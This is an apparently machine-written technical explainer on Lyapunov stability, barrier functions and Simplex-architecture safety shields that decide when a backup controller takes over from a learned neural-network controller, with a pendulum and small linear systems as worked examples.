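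V can keep falling along this motion because some of its sublevel sets are unbounded. For c below 1, the set V ≤ c is a bounded region around the origin. From c = 1 upwards, it contains the entire x-axis, so the state can escape to infinity without V having to rise. Barbashin and Krasovskii therefore required V to be "infinitely large", now called radially unbounded, meaning that V(x) tends to infinity as |x| does. Every sublevel set is then bounded, and if dV/dt is also negative definite, the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable, so the system converges to it from every state. The pendulum's energy is not radially unbounded, since its height term never exceeds 2. A shield does not need this property because it uses only one sublevel set, and only that set has to be bounded.

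### Linear systems

For a linear system x' = Ax, where A is a matrix, algebra alone yields a Lyapunov function. Try V = xᵀPx with a symmetric matrix P. By the product rule,

dV/dt = (Ax)ᵀPx + xᵀP(Ax) = xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x.

To make this equal to −xᵀQx for a chosen positive definite matrix Q, P must satisfy the Lyapunov equation,

AᵀP + PA = −Q.

Lyapunov proved that this equation has a positive definite solution P for every such Q exactly when the system is asymptotically stable. The value xᵀPx is the integral of xᵀQx over the whole future motion from x. Stability makes this integral finite, and V falls over time because less of the motion remains to be integrated.

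A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, and in coordinates z₁, …, zₙ along them V = λ₁z₁² + … + λₙzₙ², where the eigenvalues λᵢ are positive. Each sublevel set V ≤ c is therefore an ellipsoid with semi-axes √(c/λᵢ). The ellipse that Hobbs and colleagues draw for the damped spring is one example, and their V solves the equation for the diagonal matrix Q with entries 0.2 and 2.

If sin θ is replaced with θ and Q is the identity matrix, the pendulum has the solution

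V = 10.05θ² + θω + 10ω².

For the real pendulum, the error in this replacement is at most |θ|³/6. Bounding its effect on dV/dt shows that V still falls everywhere in the ellipse V ≤ 8 except at the resting point. At zero speed, the ellipse extends to 51 degrees, whereas the energy certifies every angle below 180. The quadratic function takes less insight to find, but with this bound it certifies a much smaller region.

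### Does a Lyapunov function always exist?

A converse theorem shows that if an equilibrium is stable, a suitable V exists. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) surveys these theorems. Konstantin Persidskii proved the first general one, for equilibria that are stable but need not attract nearby motions. His V(x, t) is the closest that the motion passing through x at time t has come to the equilibrium since a fixed starting time. This minimum cannot increase as the motion continues. It also cannot be tiny when x is far from the equilibrium, because stability means that a motion that had once come so close would have stayed close.

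For asymptotic stability, José Luis Massera generalised the integral from the linear case in 1949. He took

V(x) = ∫₀^∞ α(|x(t)|) dt,

where x(t) is the motion from x and α is a positive function that shrinks fast enough near zero to keep the integral finite. For x' = −x³, the choice α(s) = s² fails because the motion decays too slowly, but α(s) = s⁴ gives V = x²/2. In general dV/dt = −α(|x|), since the part of the integral already covered drops out.

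Massera and Jaroslav Kurzweil then submitted stronger results within two months of each other in 1955. For dynamics that do not depend on time, their theorem is as follows:

*Let f be continuous, and let x = 0 be a uniformly globally asymptotically stable equilibrium of x' = f(x). Then there is an infinitely differentiable, positive definite and radially unbounded V whose rate of change is negative definite.*

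"Uniformly" means that the same bounds on the size and speed of the return hold for all motions starting within a given distance. Kurzweil did not make Massera's assumption that each starting state has only one motion. Kellett notes that a merely stable equilibrium may have only time-dependent Lyapunov functions, even when the dynamics do not depend on time. In that case, the theorem does not provide a fixed sublevel set.

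Vladimir Zubov's theorem recovers the entire region of attraction. He looked for a V that is zero at the equilibrium, stays below 1 in the region and approaches 1 at its boundary, with

dV/dt = −h(x)(1 − V)

for some positive definite h. (Zubov's original equation has another positive factor, which h can absorb.) Such a V exists whenever the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. For x' = −x + kx³, V = kx² and h = 2kx² solve the equation, and V reaches 1 exactly at |x| = 1/√k. The sublevel sets of Zubov's function fill the region of attraction as the level approaches 1, so in principle a shield does not have to sacrifice recoverable states.

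These theorems seldom supply a formula for a Lyapunov function. Massera's integral requires the solutions that the direct method was meant to avoid, and Zubov's partial differential equation is usually hard to solve. The theorems do guarantee that there is a Lyapunov function to find in a search among all smooth functions. Kellett compares them to Claude Shannon's theorem in information theory, which set a limit for communication codes without showing how to build one that reaches it.

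A search among simpler functions can fail even if the system is stable. In *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field With No Polynomial Lyapunov Function*, Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026) proved this for a system of two cubic equations with integer coefficients, and checked the main result in the proof language Lean. In polar coordinates the system is

r' = r³(5 cos 2φ − 1), φ' = r².

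On each turn around the origin, the state's distance from the origin twice grows about 34-fold, but the state ends the turn about 535 times closer than it began. The function r²e^(−5 sin 2φ) is a Lyapunov function for this system, but no polynomial of any degree is. The proof compares the parts of the functions on the unit circle that repeat twice per turn. The system requires a part of size 5/2, but a polynomial can contribute less than 1 and the slack in the inequality dV/dt ≤ 0 at most 1.

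This example has limited relevance to most shields. Its equations have no linear terms, so convergence near the origin is slower than exponential. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (Ahmadi and Parrilo, 2013) cites a result by Matthew Peet that polynomial systems with locally exponential convergence do have polynomial Lyapunov functions on bounded sets. But this result too shows only that such functions exist, and the degree needed may be high.

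Nikolai Chetaev simplified the theorems on instability by showing that V needs to be positive and increasing only in a region that touches the equilibrium. For example, V = x₁² meets this condition for the system x₁' = x₁, x₂' = −x₂.

### Disturbances

All the results so far assume that the equations are exact. A constant torque d, however small, is enough to push the pendulum past its energy limit. With this torque, dE/dt = −0.1ω² + ωd, which is positive whenever ω is between 0 and 10d. The angular velocity always passes through this range near the top of a swing, so the set E ≤ 0.5 is no longer invariant.

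A system that converges when undisturbed can still respond strongly to a small disturbance. Loria and Panteley describe a system with one variable, x, which moves towards zero at speed 1/(t + 1) when it is far away and exponentially once it is near. Every undisturbed motion converges, but the restoring speed far from zero fades with time, so even a tiny constant push drives x to infinity if the motion starts late enough.

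In 1989 Eduardo Sontag introduced input-to-state stability, which limits the effect of a disturbance according to its size. For a radially unbounded Lyapunov function V, the condition is

dV/dt ≤ −α(|x|) + γ(|d|),

where α and γ are continuous, zero at zero and increase without bound. If the state is far from the equilibrium compared with the disturbance, the first term dominates and V falls. The state therefore ends up in a neighbourhood of the equilibrium whose size depends on the largest disturbance, and it converges fully if the disturbance dies out.

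The damped spring shows how to turn this inequality into a safety margin. With a disturbing force d, the function from Hobbs and colleagues satisfies

dV/dt = −0.2x₁² − 2x₂² + (0.2x₁ + 2.2x₂)d ≤ −0.1x₁² − x₂² + 1.31d².

The first two terms on the right sum to at most −0.08V. At V = 1, the right side is therefore negative for any force up to 0.24, so the ellipse V ≤ 1 remains invariant. Unlike the pendulum's energy, this V falls at every state except rest, so the system can tolerate some disturbance at every point on the boundary.

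### Sampled time

A digital controller reads the state at intervals and holds its command constant in between. If the state after one interval is F(x), the condition on dV/dt becomes

V(F(x)) ≤ V(x), or V(next) ≤ V(now).

If this is true throughout a sublevel set, a state that starts in the set stays in it at every later sample. For a linear system with F(x) = Ax, choosing V = xᵀPx gives AᵀPA − P = −Q, the discrete Lyapunov equation, also called the Stein equation.

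A command that satisfies the continuous condition may fail the sampled one. For example, the correcting shield's torque is 0.08 at E = 0.5 and ω = 0.8. If the controller holds this torque for 0.1 units of time while the pendulum is moving outwards, the pendulum slows down, friction weakens and the energy rises to about 0.5002. A sampled shield has to predict the energy at the next reading and choose a slightly smaller torque. Even then, V(next) ≤ V(now) does not limit V between readings, so the designer needs a separate bound for that interval.

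### How the method reached Western engineers

LaSalle wrote in 1964 that the method had "lain dormant for half a century" until Soviet researchers revived it less than 20 years earlier. He said they had a virtual monopoly on it for over a decade after the Second World War. Anatolii Lur'e and V. N. Postnikov had already applied it in 1944 to control systems with nonlinear actuators. Szego observes in *On the Application of Liapunov's Second Method to the Stability Analysis* that Soviet control engineers used it almost exclusively to derive algebraic conditions for stability.

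In 1960 Rudolf Kalman and J. E. Bertram introduced the method to American engineers in a two-part paper, one part on continuous systems and the other on sampled ones. LaSalle and Lefschetz's book followed a year later. Kellett counts five English-language books from the 1960s that summarised much of the theory, alongside many translations from Russian. He suggests that Soviet successes in space after Sputnik's launch in October 1957 were one reason for these publications, but he also points to scientific exchange. The International Federation of Automatic Control began in 1957, and its first two presidents were an American and a Russian. A British government translation of Lur'e's book also appeared in 1957, so work on it had probably begun before the launch.

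Engineers also began to use V to design controllers. In the approach LaSalle described in 1964, the designer chooses a positive definite V that measures the control error, then selects an admissible input u that makes dV/dt negative. But LaSalle reported "a complete lack of success" in using computers to apply the method to any general type of system.

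## Does a proof of stability keep a system out of danger?

A proof of stability alone does not keep a system out of danger. An asymptotically stable system eventually comes to rest, but it may first pass through states that damage the machine. A Lyapunov function can rule those states out if one of its sublevel sets fits inside the permitted region. Such a set often leaves out many harmless states, and barrier functions allow safe sets of other shapes.

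### A stable system that breaks its limit

Consider the system

x₁' = −x₁ + 10x₂, x₂' = −x₂,

and suppose that the machine breaks if |x₁| exceeds 2. Both roots of the characteristic equation are −1, so the system converges to zero from every state. From the state (0, 1), the solution is x₂ = e^(−t) and x₁ = 10te^(−t). While x₂ decays, it drives x₁ upwards with ten times its own value. x₁ passes the limit after 0.26 units of time, peaks at 10/e, or about 3.7, and does not fall below 2 again until 2.5 units have passed.

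This is consistent with Lyapunov's definition of stability, which covers only motions that start close enough to zero, and (0, 1) is not close enough for a limit of 2.

A system can also be safe without being stable. If a network keeps the pendulum swinging forever with E below 0.5, the pendulum stays within its limit but never comes to rest. *Handling Control System Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of a moving point whose controller keeps it safe but fails to bring it to the target.

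Computer scientists draw a similar distinction for programs between safety properties, which mean that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which mean that something good eventually does. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the notion of safety to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work. They treat asymptotic stability as a liveness property and the invariance of a set as a safety property, and argue that control theorists have given safety much less attention.

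### How much does a sublevel set leave out?

The Lyapunov equation from the previous section, with Q equal to the identity matrix, gives P = [[0.5, 2.5], [2.5, 25.5]] for this system. The Lyapunov function and its rate of change are therefore

V = 0.5x₁² + 5x₁x₂ + 25.5x₂², dV/dt = −x₁² − x₂².

Every ellipse V ≤ c is invariant. The largest one that stays within the limit |x₁| ≤ 2 touches the lines x₁ = 2 and x₁ = −2. On the line x₁ = 2, V is smallest at x₂ = −0.196, where it is about 1.02, so this ellipse is V ≤ 1.02.

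When x₁ = 0, this ellipse contains only the states with |x₂| up to 0.2. But |x₁| peaks at 10|x₂|/e in a motion from (0, x₂), so every such start with |x₂| up to 0.54 is safe. The ellipse is very conservative, covering about 30% of the area of the full safe set, which contains every start from which |x₁| never exceeds 2.

Some of this loss comes from the choice of Q. The function V = x₁² + 25x₂² has

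dV/dt = −2(x₁ − 5x₂)²,

which is never positive. Its largest sublevel set within the limit is V ≤ 4. This has twice the area of the first ellipse and admits starts (0, x₂) with |x₂| up to 0.4. The rest of the full safe set has a curved boundary that this ellipse does not follow.

### Nagumo's condition

In 1942 the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo found a condition for invariance that does not depend on an equilibrium. For a set defined by a smooth function h, it takes the following form:

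*Suppose that x' = f(x) has exactly one solution from each state, and that the gradient of h is not zero where h = 0. Then the set h ≥ 0 is invariant if and only if dh/dt ≥ 0 at every state where h = 0.*

The gradient of h at the boundary points into the set. If dh/dt is positive there, the velocity also points inwards, and if dh/dt is zero, the velocity runs along the boundary. The theorem sets no condition on the interior, because a motion has to reach the boundary before it can leave the set.

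For the limit x₁ ≤ 2, take h = 2 − x₁. At the boundary, where x₁ = 2,

dh/dt = −x₁' = 2 − 10x₂,

which is negative when x₂ is above 0.2. The permitted region is therefore not invariant. A state with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.3 is still within the limit, but x₁ is about to exceed it. A safe set has to exclude such states, and also the earlier states that lead to them.

Nagumo's own theorem covers closed sets of any shape, including those with corners. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) states the modern version, in which the velocity at each boundary point must lie in the tangent cone, which contains the directions that do not lead out of the set.

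Both assumptions in the theorem for h are necessary. For x' = √|x| and the set x ≤ 0, the condition holds because the velocity is zero at the boundary. One solution starting at x = 0 stays there forever, but another, x = t²/4, leaves the set immediately. Nagumo's basic theorem guarantees only that some solution stays in the set. To show that every solution does, he added a bound on how quickly f can change near the set. The theorem for h also needs the gradient of h to be nonzero at the boundary. For x' = 1 and h = −x³, the safe set is again x ≤ 0. The condition holds because dh/dt = −3x² is zero at the boundary, but the state still leaves the set.

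Nagumo wrote in German about where the solutions of differential equations can lie, and did not discuss machines. Ames and colleagues list several independent rediscoveries of his theorem, including those by Jean-Michel Bony and Haïm Brezis around 1970. Menner and Lavretsky, engineers at Boeing and its subsidiary Aurora Flight Sciences, published an English version, *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (2024). *Control of Flight* (2026) uses the theorem as a basis for controllers that keep aircraft within operating limits.

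### Barrier certificates

Prajna and Jadbabaie's *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004) turned invariance into a method for checking whole systems. The user specifies a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states. A barrier certificate is a function B that is at most zero on the starting states, positive on the unsafe states, and never increasing along the system's motion where B = 0. The surface B = 0 then separates every possible motion from the unsafe states. As in Lyapunov's direct method, the user doesn't have to solve the equations or calculate which states the system can reach. The method can also cover disturbances, if B never increases where B = 0 under any disturbance that could occur.

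As printed, their first theorem omits the gradient assumption. The system x' = 1 with B = x³ meets all the theorem's conditions for a start at −1 and an unsafe state at 1, yet it moves from −1 to 1. Ames and colleagues acknowledge the same omission in one of their own earlier theorems. In *Characterizing Safety*, Konda, Ames and Coogan remove the need for the assumption by imposing a suitable condition throughout the system's domain instead of only at the boundary.

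Prajna and Jadbabaie also give a stricter version in which B must not increase anywhere. This version is sound without any assumption about the gradient. Any weighted average of two functions that meet the stricter conditions also meets them, so the certificates form a convex set. This makes them easier to compute, because optimisation programs can search a convex set efficiently. The boundary-only version lacks this property because each candidate B has a different boundary. However, the stricter version rules out more functions, so it may fail to certify a safe system.

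### The control barrier condition

A shield needs a condition on the input as well as on the state. Wieland and Allgöwer (2007), in *Constructive Safety using Control Barrier Functions*, extended barrier certificates to systems with an input. In effect, they required that at each state some available input makes dh/dt ≥ 0. This is stricter than necessary in the interior of the safe set, where h could fall for a while without danger.

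Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, introduced the modern approach in 2014. In its simplest current form, h is a control barrier function if at every state there is an available input u such that

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The general definition replaces αh with any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0. Far inside the set, h may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all.

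The proof that h stays nonnegative is short. By the product rule,

d/dt (e^(αt)h) = e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh) ≥ 0.

So e^(αt)h never decreases, and h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt). If h starts positive, it stays positive, and if it starts at zero, it cannot become negative as long as the inequality also holds slightly outside the set. With α = 1, the system takes at least 0.69 time units to lose half its remaining margin.

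If the inequality also holds outside the set, it brings the system back. There h is negative, so −αh is positive and h must rise. Ames and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that this helps when noise or model errors push a system out of its safe set.

For bounded sets, the general condition excludes nothing that Nagumo's would allow. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, prove that if a bounded set h ≥ 0 is invariant, some increasing function α(h) satisfies dh/dt ≥ −α(h) throughout it. For unbounded sets this can fail. Their example is

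x₁' = −½x₂, x₂' = 1 − x₁³, h = x₂ − x₁²,

for which dh/dt = 1 + x₁h. At the boundary dh/dt is 1, so the set is invariant. But at any fixed positive h, dh/dt has no lower bound, because x₁ can be as negative as one likes. No function of h alone can therefore satisfy the condition.

The condition also suits numerical searches. If α is a fixed constant, the inequality is linear in h, so weighted averages of valid functions remain valid. In *Permissive Barrier Certificates for Safe Stabilization Using Sum-of-squares*, Wang, Han and Egerstedt (2018) showed that the relaxed condition certified a much larger region for a two-variable system than the requirement that h never falls.

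### An energy limit as a barrier

The pendulum's barrier function, h = 0.5 − E, is one case of h = c − V, where V is a Lyapunov function and c is the chosen level. Since dh/dt = −dV/dt, the control barrier condition becomes

dV/dt ≤ α(c − V).

A Lyapunov decrease requires dV/dt ≤ 0 at every state, so it satisfies the barrier condition throughout the sublevel set V ≤ c. The barrier condition is weaker because it lets V rise while V is below c. The two conditions agree only at V = c, where both require dV/dt ≤ 0.

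For the pendulum with h = 0.5 − E and α = 1, the condition is

ωu − 0.1ω² ≤ 0.5 − E.

At E = 0.1 and ω = 0.4, the barrier condition permits any torque up to 1.04. The Lyapunov condition, which requires that E never rise, would allow at most 0.04, just enough to cancel friction. At the energy limit, with E = 0.5 and ω = 0.8, both conditions give the correcting shield's earlier bound of 0.08. If E could never rise, a pendulum resting at the bottom could never begin to swing, and the network could do nothing useful. Under the barrier condition, the network can swing the pendulum freely at low energy. A later section shows how a shield uses this condition to correct the network's commands.

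The definition also requires that a suitable input always exists. For the pendulum, turning the motor off is a suitable input everywhere in the set. A designer can therefore impose two conditions on the same function V. The network has to satisfy the weaker barrier condition, and the backup controller has to make V decrease or at least not rise.

### When is another shape better?

A Lyapunov sublevel set inside the backup controller's region of attraction is useful when the machine must be able to return to rest. A general barrier function guarantees only that the machine stays in the function's set, but that set can have almost any shape and does not have to contain an equilibrium.

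A different shape can make the safe set much larger. Wang and colleagues first prove that the largest barrier region is at least as large as the largest sublevel set, because h = c − V is one of the available barrier functions. They then search for a larger region in which the given V still decreases, so convergence remains guaranteed. For one system with three variables, the largest sublevel set they found was a ball, and the barrier function gave an ellipsoid with 297.4% more volume.

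Even that ellipsoid is conservative. The system is

x₁' = −x₁ + x₂x₃², x₂' = −x₂, x₃' = −x₃.

Since x₂ and x₃ decay exponentially regardless of x₁, the term x₂x₃² also decays to zero, and x₁ then converges to zero. The true region of attraction is therefore the whole space.

Wang and colleagues also tested systems with several round obstacles. The sublevel set had a fixed shape, so it could grow only until it touched the first obstacle, while the barrier region could shift and stretch until it touched all of them.

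For the two-variable system at the start of this section, a suitable barrier function recovers the entire safe set. One such function, h, is 2 minus the highest value that |x₁| will reach from the current state onwards. That highest value cannot rise over time, so h cannot fall, and the set where h ≥ 0 contains exactly the safe starting states. The highest value is also a Lyapunov function, because it is zero only at rest and never increases. So sublevel sets are not always conservative, but finding the right V can be difficult, and here it requires solving the system's equations.

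### One function for safety and convergence

Designers often want a machine to reach a target and avoid danger on the way. One approach uses a control Lyapunov function, for which some input always makes V fall, and a separate control barrier function. The two are compatible if at every safe state a single input satisfies both conditions, and strictly compatible if it satisfies them with some margin. Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, show that a system can have both functions without having a strictly compatible pair. An energy limit avoids this conflict when the target is the equilibrium of V, because its barrier function is h = c − V, which rises whenever V falls.

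In 2016 Muhammad Romdlony and Bayu Jayawardhana proposed a single smooth function for both stability and safety, the control Lyapunov–barrier function. It is positive on the unsafe states, and at every safe state except the target, some input can make it decrease. They meant it for avoiding bounded sets of unsafe states, such as an obstacle. In 2020 Braun and Kellett proved in *Comment on “Stabilization with guaranteed safety using Control Lyapunov–Barrier Function”* that no such function exists for a bounded unsafe set, so the examples in the original paper did not satisfy its assumptions.

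Viewed as a landscape, the function must form a bowl around the target, with a hill where the obstacle is. On the side of the hill away from the target there has to be a pass, where the ground slopes down to the left and right but is level at the top. The function's gradient is zero at that point, so no input can make the function decrease. A continuous controller has a similar problem. It must send some states around the left side of the obstacle and others around the right, so there is some state in between that it sends around neither side.

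*Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (2020) shows that the 2016 conditions also force the boundary of the unsafe set to lie on a single level curve of the function. Mestres and Cortés prove that even separate functions cannot be strictly compatible if part of the unsafe set is bounded and isolated. They also prove that, when the safe set is bounded, both a combined function and a strictly compatible pair exist if one controller satisfies the barrier condition with some margin and another stabilises the system.

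Another approach gives safety priority and allows V to rise when the two aims conflict. The machine then stays safe but may get stuck. Suppose a point in the plane moves straight towards a target, and a shield removes only the part of its velocity that would take it into an obstacle. If the obstacle is directly in the way, the shield removes the entire velocity at its edge and the point stops. A slight sideways push lets the point slide around a round obstacle, but if the obstacle is wide and nearly flat, the point slides back to the middle and stays there. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada derive conditions under which such unwanted equilibria are asymptotically stable, and note that they can appear even in linear systems with one convex unsafe set. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) extends the analysis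 to places where the boundaries of several constraints meet.

As a remedy, Braun and Kellett propose nonsmooth functions, which can have a crease where the controller switches between going left and going right. According to *Safe stabilization using generalized Lyapunov barrier function* (2024), another method treats the unwanted equilibria as additional unsafe states, but the designer has to find them first, which is hard for complicated systems.

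*Safe exploration in model-based reinforcement learning using control barrier functions* (Cohen and Belta, 2023) defines B = (b(x) − b(0))², where b is a function that becomes infinite at the boundary of the safe set. B and its gradient are zero at the target, x = 0, so a correction proportional to the gradient disappears there and leaves the target an equilibrium. Near the boundary, the correction grows strong enough to keep the system inside the safe set. It can also exceed what a real motor can deliver, so the designer has to choose its strength carefully.

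More recent work checks compatibility before relying on it. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025) gives conditions that account for input limits and that a program can verify over the whole safe set. If the conditions hold, a formula combines the two functions into one smooth function, and no optimisation is needed while the machine runs. *Characterization of Safe Stabilization and Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions via Zubov Equation Formulation* (2026) adapts Zubov's equation to describe the largest set of states from which a controller can reach the target safely. It also assumes compatibility, which excludes cases where safety and convergence are each achievable but no single input achieves both.

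## How does a shield decide when to take over from a learned controller?

A switching shield takes over when the learned controller's next command could bring the machine to a state from which the backup controller can no longer keep it safe. To apply this rule, a designer has to find out which states the backup can recover from, and how far the machine can move before the shield checks again. The earliest method used a Lyapunov function to find the recoverable states, and many designs still do. Others simulate the backup's escape manoeuvre while the machine runs.

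### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture in 1994 as a safe way to test complex new controllers on critical machines. An unverified advanced controller normally runs the machine, while a decision module reads the machine's state at regular intervals and switches to a backup controller when necessary. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) explain in *RSimplex* that the architecture tolerates errors in the advanced controller's specification, design or code. The backup controller and the decision module must be free of such errors.

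Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, define three nested sets of states:

- A *safe* state is within the machine's limits.
- A *recoverable* state is one where the backup can take over and keep the machine within its limits forever.
- A *switching* state is recoverable, but the advanced controller could bring the machine to an unrecoverable state before the next check.

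For the pendulum with the 60-degree limit, a state at 55 degrees with an outward speed of 1 is safe but not recoverable. The states around the bottom with E ≤ 0.5 are recoverable, and so are some states with more energy. For example, a pendulum at 50 degrees moving inwards at speed 0.62 has E = 0.55, but friction removes about 0.14 as it swings across, so it reaches only 54 degrees on the other side. A shield that uses the energy limit would intervene here unnecessarily.

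Yang and colleagues' decision module computes which states the machine could reach during the next period under the proposed command. It accepts the command if none of these states is unsafe and every state possible at the end of the period is recoverable. The safety proof is by induction. The machine starts in a recoverable state and each accepted command leads to another, so when the module rejects a command, the machine is still in a recoverable state and the backup can take over.

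### A switching rule for the pendulum

For the pendulum, a bound on the energy can replace the computation of reachable states. Suppose that the motor's torque is at most 1 in either direction and that the shield decides every 0.05 units of time, which for the one-metre rod is about 60 times a second. While E is at most 0.5, the speed is at most 1, so

dE/dt = ωu − 0.1ω² ≤ |ω| |u| ≤ 1.

The energy can therefore rise by at most 0.05 in one period. The shield passes on the network's torque if E ≤ 0.45 and otherwise turns the motor off. If E is at most 0.45 at one check, it stays at or below 0.5 until the next. If E is between 0.45 and 0.5 at a check, the motor is off until the next, so the energy cannot rise. E therefore never exceeds 0.5, whatever torque the network outputs.

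This rule ignores the proposed torque, so it also rejects harmless commands, such as braking at E = 0.47. A finer rule takes the torque into account. Within the limit, gravity, friction and the motor together can change the speed by at most 0.1 in one period. The power ωu therefore stays below its current value plus 0.1|u|, and the shield can accept any torque for which

E + 0.05(ωu + 0.1|u|) ≤ 0.5.

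At E = 0.47 and ω = 0.8, a torque of 0.5 makes the left side 0.4925, so the shield accepts it. Turning the motor off passes the test whenever E is within the limit.

### The largest ellipsoid

Most machines do not have such a convenient energy function. In 1999 Danbing Seto and Sha described a method for machines whose dynamics are linear, or nearly linear, around the equilibrium. They modeled the machine as x' = Ax + Bu and used a linear backup controller, u = Kx. They then looked for the largest ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 in which the backup works without exceeding any limit on the state or the motor.

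The problem is easier to solve in terms of the inverse matrix, Q = P⁻¹. The volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to the square root of Q's determinant. The greatest value of aᵀx on the ellipsoid is √(aᵀQa), so limits on x become limits on Q. The task is then to make the determinant of Q as large as possible, subject to three kinds of condition:

- (A + BK)Q + Q(A + BK)ᵀ has no positive eigenvalues, so xᵀPx never increases under the backup.
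- aᵢᵀQaᵢ ≤ 1 for every state limit aᵢᵀx ≤ 1.
- KQKᵀ ≤ m², where m is the greatest input the motor can deliver.

These are called linear matrix inequalities because the unknown matrix Q appears in them only linearly. Standard programs can reliably find the best Q overall, rather than one that is only locally best.

The system from the previous section, with x₁' = −x₁ + 10x₂, x₂' = −x₂ and the limit |x₁| ≤ 2, is small enough to solve by hand. Write q₁ and q₃ for the diagonal entries of Q and q₂ for the other entry. The state limit requires q₁ ≤ 4, and the first condition reduces to

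q₁q₃ − q₂² ≥ 25q₃².

The left side is the determinant. It is largest when q₁ = 4, q₂ = 0 and q₃ = 0.16, which gives the ellipse x₁² + 25x₂² ≤ 4. This is the better of the two ellipses found earlier, so no other invariant ellipse within the limit has a larger area.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) applied Seto and Sha's method to a Furuta pendulum, which balances upright at the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm, in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*. The advanced controller was a neural network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation. The shield computed xᵀPx from the two angles and their speeds, and switched to a linear backup controller when the value reached 1. In one test, a push made the network drive the pendulum towards instability, and the backup recovered it. Computing xᵀPx took less than half a microsecond.

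The shield also took over if the network's output arrived late. The network ran under Linux, whose response times vary, while the backup and the decision module ran under a separate real-time operating system on the same chip. The round trip to the network took up to 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond control period.

However, the shield tested the current state instead of predicting the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires the prediction, since one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region between checks. They left it out because computing time was limited, the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. The backup also recovered from every simulated start on the ellipsoid's boundary when they varied the model's parameters by 5%. These results support their choice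 but do not prove it safe. The pendulum rule accounts for movement between checks by switching at 0.45 instead of 0.5.

### Handing control back

If the shield returns control as soon as the state is back inside the boundary, the network may push it straight out again. Nesti and colleagues therefore returned control only after xᵀPx had fallen below 0.1, a value they chose by experiment. The pendulum's shield could similarly take over at E = 0.45 and return control at 0.3. With the motor off, friction takes about five units of time to reduce the energy from 0.49 to 0.3, or 1.6 seconds for the one-metre rod. A backup that brakes with the torque u = −ω stays within the motor's limit and, at any given speed, removes energy 11 times as fast as friction alone.

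Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, return control to the learned controller when the barrier function h is at least as large as the amount it would change over several periods at its present rate. They chose this rule by judgement because they reasoned that the hand-back does not affect safety. That is true only if the shield also applies its takeover test to the learned controller's first command, but their decision logic, as written, skips the test in that step.

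The pendulum shows why the test is needed. With the motor off, E = 0.49 and ω = 0.9, the energy is falling by 0.081 per unit of time. At that rate it would change by 0.0081 over two periods. This is less than the remaining margin of 0.01, so a two-period version of the rule would return control. If the network then applied a torque of 1 in the direction of motion, the energy would reach 0.53 before the next check, above the limit of 0.5.

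### Recovery deadlines and changing limits

Stability guarantees that the backup brings the machine back eventually, but some machines have to recover by a deadline. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, add a deadline to the ellipsoid method. They require V = xᵀPx to shrink by at least a fraction α in every period, with

α = 1 − (r/R)^(2/N).

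Here R is the distance from the equilibrium to the farthest point of the safe region's boundary, r is the distance to the nearest point on the boundary of the region where the main controller normally works, and N is the number of periods before the deadline. If r is half of R and the deadline is 2.5 seconds with a period of 20 milliseconds, V must fall by 1.1% per period. The program also searches for the backup's gains K. Because the product KQ would make the conditions nonlinear, the program treats it as a single unknown and calculates K afterwards.

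In simulations of an aircraft's pitch, this method found backups that acted every 20 to 120 milliseconds for a deadline of one second. With a deadline of 2.5 seconds, a backup that acted only every 300 milliseconds was fast enough. For an inverted pendulum on a cart, the one-second deadline left safe regions too small to use, while deadlines of 2 and 2.5 seconds worked. All the simulated motions that Adhikary and Dey plot recovered in time. The backup can meet a tighter deadline from fewer states, so the network has a smaller region to operate in.

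The proof of the deadline has a gap, though, because it assumes that distance from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to √V, which is true only if the ellipsoid is a sphere. With V = x₁² + 25x₂², for example, moving from the state (0, 0.4) to (1, 0) reduces V from 4 to 1 but increases the distance from 0.4 to 1. A sound version would replace r and R with levels of V. The results are also for linearised models, so they do not show how the backups would perform on the nonlinear machines.

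The limits can change while the machine runs, for instance when an obstacle appears, and the old ellipsoid may then overlap with newly forbidden states. Designing a new backup takes time, so *Emergency-Brake Simplex* (Shen and Wang, 2025) keeps the backup and moves the state that it steers towards. The new ellipsoid is centred on this target and passes through the machine's present state. After a change of coordinates that turns the ellipsoid into a sphere, safety requires the target to be no farther from the present state than from any forbidden boundary.

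In numerical simulations, finding a new target was 100 to 10,000 times faster than redesigning the controller. With a deadline of 1.5 seconds, finding a new target succeeded in 49.44% of cases, and redesign never did. A machine that relies on this method therefore also needs another way to stop when it can't find a safe target.

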